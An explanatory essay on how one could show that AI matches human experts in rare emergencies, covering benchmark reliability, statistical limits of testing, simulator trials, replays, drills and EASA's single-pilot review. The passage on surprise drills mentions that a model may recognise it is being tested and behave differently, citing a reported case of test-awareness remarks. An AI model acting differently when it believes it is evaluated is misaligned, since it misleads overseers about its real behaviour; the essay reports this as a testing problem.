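Even for programmers, repeated attempts help less than that calculation suggests. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. Operators could give those tasks to a person if they knew in advance which ones they were, but with a rare failure there is no earlier attempt to tell them.

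The right standard is still how well human experts do, not perfection. METR mostly times people's successful attempts, so its time horizons don't measure how often experts fail. If experts handle a type of emergency correctly only 30% of the time, an AI that succeeds half the time would be an improvement.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging about reliability, but only with the adapter, where it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning-effort settings. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did worse at low effort than at none. A system whose performance depends this much on the surrounding software would need to be tested in the exact setup people planned to use.

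### What the puzzles leave out

ARC-AGI-3 has no time pressure, because nothing in the game changes until the player acts. Adding it would probably favour machines. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a machine isn't subject to the stress that investigators blamed for part of Sullenberger's speed error. The exception is an emergency that allows only a few seconds to respond, because an experienced person can recognise a familiar danger almost at once, while a language model may still be reasoning.

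**Misleading instruments** don't occur in the games either, since the grid always shows the true state. It isn't clear whether they would favour AI or human experts. Software can check many times a second whether every sensor reading is physically consistent, and the pilots Casner tested often had trouble recognising that an instrument had failed. But software has only its sensors, whereas a person can also look out of the window, smell smoke or phone somebody standing next to the equipment.

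**Irreversible actions** make exploration dangerous. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can press a key just to see what it does, and can usually undo the result. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training that solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of the test by systematically trying actions and recording where they led. Nobody could find out how a reactor works that way. For now this probably favours people, who are used to holding back when an action could kill somebody. Astra's ability to solve problems with few actions favours AI, because a responder that needs fewer experiments takes fewer risks. A machine could also try its plan in a simulator first, if there were an accurate one.

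**Physical skill** gives people an advantage in most places, because somebody may have to climb over wreckage, force open a valve or hold a wound closed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but sorting parts is repetitive work in a place arranged for it. Where the controls are electronic, this advantage disappears or reverses, as with the NASA software that landed an airliner by controlling engine thrust.

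**Coordination with other people** is missing from the games and from most of METR's tasks. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than ordinary jobs, which often involve dealing with others and have no automatic test of success. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. People probably have an advantage in coordination because they can use relationships and authority built before the emergency. Sullenberger and his first officer, for example, could divide the work with hardly any discussion. But people in an emergency don't always know each other well, as the men who ran past Dodge's fire showed. Several copies of one AI system could also share all their findings with each other within seconds.

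## How anyone could show that AI had matched the experts

To show that AI had matched human experts in real emergencies, somebody would have to compare the two on rare failures, because puzzle scores can't establish it. There are few such cases, which makes both learning and testing hard. Nobody can fairly test a system on an emergency that was in its training data, so each case used for training leaves one fewer for testing.

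### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has come through n trials without failing, where a trial could be an emergency, a mile or an hour of operation. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 - p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so

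p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a system that has handled 300 emergencies perfectly could still plausibly fail in one out of every 100. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that future conditions will resemble past ones, and that nobody changes the system.

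Aviation authorities generally want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this from operating records would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running nonstop. The imaginary fleet of a thousand airliners, flying 3 million hours a year, would need a thousand years.

Road deaths are more common, but the test distances are still very large. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

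Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles of driving than showing that they are as safe. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with the usual error rates would need 11 billion miles to detect the difference. If it were 5% below, the test would need 215 billion. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

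Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo drove its 271 million miles while running a public service, and engineers changed the software during that time. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive 11 billion miles. Injury crashes are frequent enough to allow comparisons much sooner, and some have already been published.

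### The limits of testing, and a Bayesian reply

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs failed independently, and each failed about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each program long enough to check its failure rate, but they would have no practical way to check that the failures were independent. The same objection applies to using one AI model to check another, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

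Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question through Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. Someone who initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s hours without one at

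t / (t + s)

On this evidence alone, a system that has run without a failure for some period has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. After ten years without a failure, for example, the chance of ten more is one half.

But engineers rarely start from ignorance. They know how they built the system and may have checked parts of it mathematically. Strigini and others later developed a cautious way of using such knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a system has no dangerous fault. The method makes the worst possible assumption about the other 10%. After n failure-free hours, the expected failure rate is then at most about 0.04/n, compared with 1/n for someone who started from ignorance. Getting the expected rate down to one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 40 million failure-free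 hours instead of a billion. A thousand machines running continuously could accumulate those hours in under five years.

The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, say that accurate reliability analysis is practical only for systems with few interacting parts that affect each other's failures in simple ways. A large neural network has billions of interacting numbers, and nobody can find a dangerous fault by reading through them. So the Bayesian reply works better for a simple safety device, such as one that limits what an AI system can do, than for the AI system itself.

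People don't have to meet this standard either. A learner gets a driving licence after a short test because examiners can assume that someone who passes has the ordinary abilities and common sense of other people. In testimony published by RAND in 2017, Kalra said a similar test could show that a driverless car has basic skills but not how safe it is.

### How many emergencies a comparison needs

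Matching the experts doesn't require one failure per billion hours. It requires handling emergencies about as well as they do, so the test is to count how often each side succeeds. Let the two success rates be p1 and p2. With a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does, the number of emergencies each side must handle is about

7.85 × [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)^2

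To tell 90% from 80%, this calculation gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 cases for each side and 400 in all. The same imaginary fleet, with sixty engine shutdowns a year, would take nearly seven years to produce that many. The 38 OECD countries, each averaging one financial crisis every 43 years, would take about 450 years, even if every crisis were independent.

Small trials often find no significant difference between AI and experts, which people may mistake for evidence of a match. If the AI and the experts each handled only 20 emergencies, and their true success rates were 90% and 80%, the trial would miss the difference more than four times in five. To support a claim that the AI matches the experts, researchers must decide in advance how much worse it could be and still count as a match. If both truly succeed 90% of the time, researchers would need about 450 emergencies for each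 group to rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points.

Giving both sides the same emergencies can reduce the number needed, because an unusually hard case then affects both scores. If the AI and the experts disagreed on only 14 of every 100 cases, about 110 shared emergencies would be enough to tell a score of 90% from one of 80%. But a real emergency happens once, and only one side can be in charge. Few operators would hand one to an unproven system, so researchers mostly have to use substitutes.

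### Simulator trials with expert crews

A simulator can put many crews and an AI system through the same emergency, so their responses can be compared directly. The results can mislead if the simulator leaves out something that matters, or if the AI system was trained in the same simulator and learned its quirks.

A trial for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shows some of the other difficulties. In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich to test what happens if one pilot flies alone while the other rests. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill while bad weather closed the nearest suitable airport. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed.

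The pilots in the simulator trial knew that something would interrupt the rest period. Experts who expect trouble probably do better than they would on an ordinary night, which would make the human baseline too high, although an unfamiliar procedure could make it too low. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar, so the trial couldn't measure how well someone performs just after waking. Pilots also said that in real life they might hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, and a simulator can't reproduce that pressure.

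Judging the crews' decisions was also hard. After the hydraulic failures, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. That ruled out the nearby airports, so they headed for London, about an hour further away. Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether these crews had forgotten reverse thrust or wanted an extra safety margin, and they left open whether landing sooner would have been safer. In a comparison with AI, judges would have to settle such questions beforehand and score the decisions without knowing whether a crew or an AI had made them.

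Nine crews were far too few to estimate success rates, as the researchers acknowledge, but the trial revealed specific problems. One pilot, flying alone, accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. Another chose Lisbon without realising the airport had closed, and found his mistake while briefing the returning captain.

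### Replaying past emergencies

Replay means giving an AI system the record of a past emergency up to some moment and asking it what to do next. It is cheap, uses real events, and lets evaluators compare the system's answers with the experts' decisions. It mainly measures how well the system diagnoses the problem and chooses the next step.

As with published medical cases, an account of how the emergency ended may already be in the model's training data or online. Researchers can avoid this problem by turning off internet access and using only emergencies that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, but they may then wait years for enough of them. Each new model has a later cutoff, so researchers have to start collecting unseen cases again.

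Hindsight is hard to remove from an accident report. Like a written medical case, the report emphasizes the details that turned out to matter, so an AI system that reads it gets an easier problem than the crew had. Raw recordings from the time are a better test, if they exist, because they include the distractions and false alarms.

A record also can't show what would have happened if the AI had turned left where the pilot turned right, so testing a different decision requires a simulator. The choice of cases can favour either the AI or the experts, as with Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes or the rescues that people remember. Testing only on emergencies rewards a system that always raises the alarm, as happened with record-breaking weather.

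### Surprise drills and near misses

Surprise drills are more like real failures than announced tests are, because people have to notice that something is wrong. An announced test would have overestimated the skill of Casner's pilots, for example. Software companies can go further than airlines by deliberately breaking part of a live service without telling the engineers on duty.

Drills have to be safe, so they leave out the most dangerous emergencies. The same drill can also surprise a crew only once, so observing 200 surprised responses to it would take about 200 crews who hadn't heard about it from colleagues. A developer can repeat a drill with an AI model by restoring the model to its earlier state each time. But the model may recognise that it is in a drill, and if it behaves differently as a result, the findings would be misleading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude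 Sonnet 4.5 sometimes generated remarks during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test.

Near misses are events that could have become disasters but didn't, such as two aircraft passing too close together. They happen far more often than disasters, so researchers can compare AI's rate with the experts' much sooner. The comparison is fair only if near misses turn into disasters equally often for both.

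An AI system that recovers badly from unfamiliar trouble could have fewer near misses than people but more disasters, just as the driverless cars in the invented example had fewer crashes than human drivers but more fatal ones. To find out whether this was happening, researchers would have to count disasters, which they were trying to avoid doing.

If an AI system does well in simulators, on recent replays and in surprise drills, a flaw in any one method is less likely to explain the result. But all three methods could leave out the same kind of emergency because nobody had imagined it.

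### How Europe's aviation regulator handled the question

EASA has had to decide what counts as enough evidence. European rules require two pilots on large airliners, and manufacturers asked about flying with fewer. They first proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, with automation making up for the second pilot's absence. Flights with only one pilot might follow. The proposal raised the same question of whether machines could do part of an expert's job in a rare emergency, though it wasn't a plan to replace pilots with AI.

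The standard was that flying with one pilot awake must be at least as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through about two dozen situations, including fires, fuel leaks and engine failures. For each one they asked what the second pilot contributes and whether anything could replace it. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for several reasons:

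- A fellow pilot notices subtle incapacitation after about 90 seconds on average, according to one old simulation study. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of it as reliably.
- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask before they can no longer act usefully.
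- Pilots check each other's decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace this check.
- Pilots flying alone get tired and need the toilet. In a separate simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period.

The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their new systems, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The conclusion therefore means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the researchers had shown the proposal to be unsafe.

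A finding from the fatigue experiment shows how easily people could make the opposite mistake. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The result is therefore little help in predicting how crews would handle a fire that starts while the second pilot is asleep.

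AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported in June that EASA wanted more research and new technology before going further. The agency plans to have airlines use advanced cockpit systems with two pilots first, and to judge the systems on data from those flights. An AI system could go through a similar stage, recording what it would have done in each emergency while people stayed in charge. This would safely collect real cases, including some that no test designer had thought of. However, the pilots' actions would change what happened next, so the flights wouldn't show whether the AI could have handled the whole emergency alone.

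### Being right too early and being wrong for years

A system could match the experts long before anyone could demonstrate it. Suppose experts handle 80% of one kind of emergency correctly, a new AI system handles 90%, and 60 such emergencies occur each year. A full comparison would take nearly seven years. In each year that people handled all 60, there would be about six more failures than if the AI had handled them.

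Developers would probably replace the system several times in those seven years. Strictly, the evidence about one version doesn't apply to the next, because an update can introduce new faults. Regulators may never have enough evidence about any version if they start again with each one, but if they carry all the old evidence over, they may approve a version that is worse than the one people tested.

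The reverse error, passing an inadequate system, is at least as easy to make. A system that succeeds in only 70% of emergencies has about a one in six chance of getting its first five right. Its maker could then truthfully advertise a perfect record, although five successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The risk grows when companies compete. If twenty companies each tested an inadequate system, and each test had a 5% chance of passing it by mistake, the chance that at least one would pass would be 64%, and any company that passed would have a strong incentive to publish its result.

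A mistaken conclusion that AI had matched the experts could last for years, because the next serious emergency might not come for a long time. If operators stopped training people in the meantime, they would also lose the human baseline they needed to discover the mistake.
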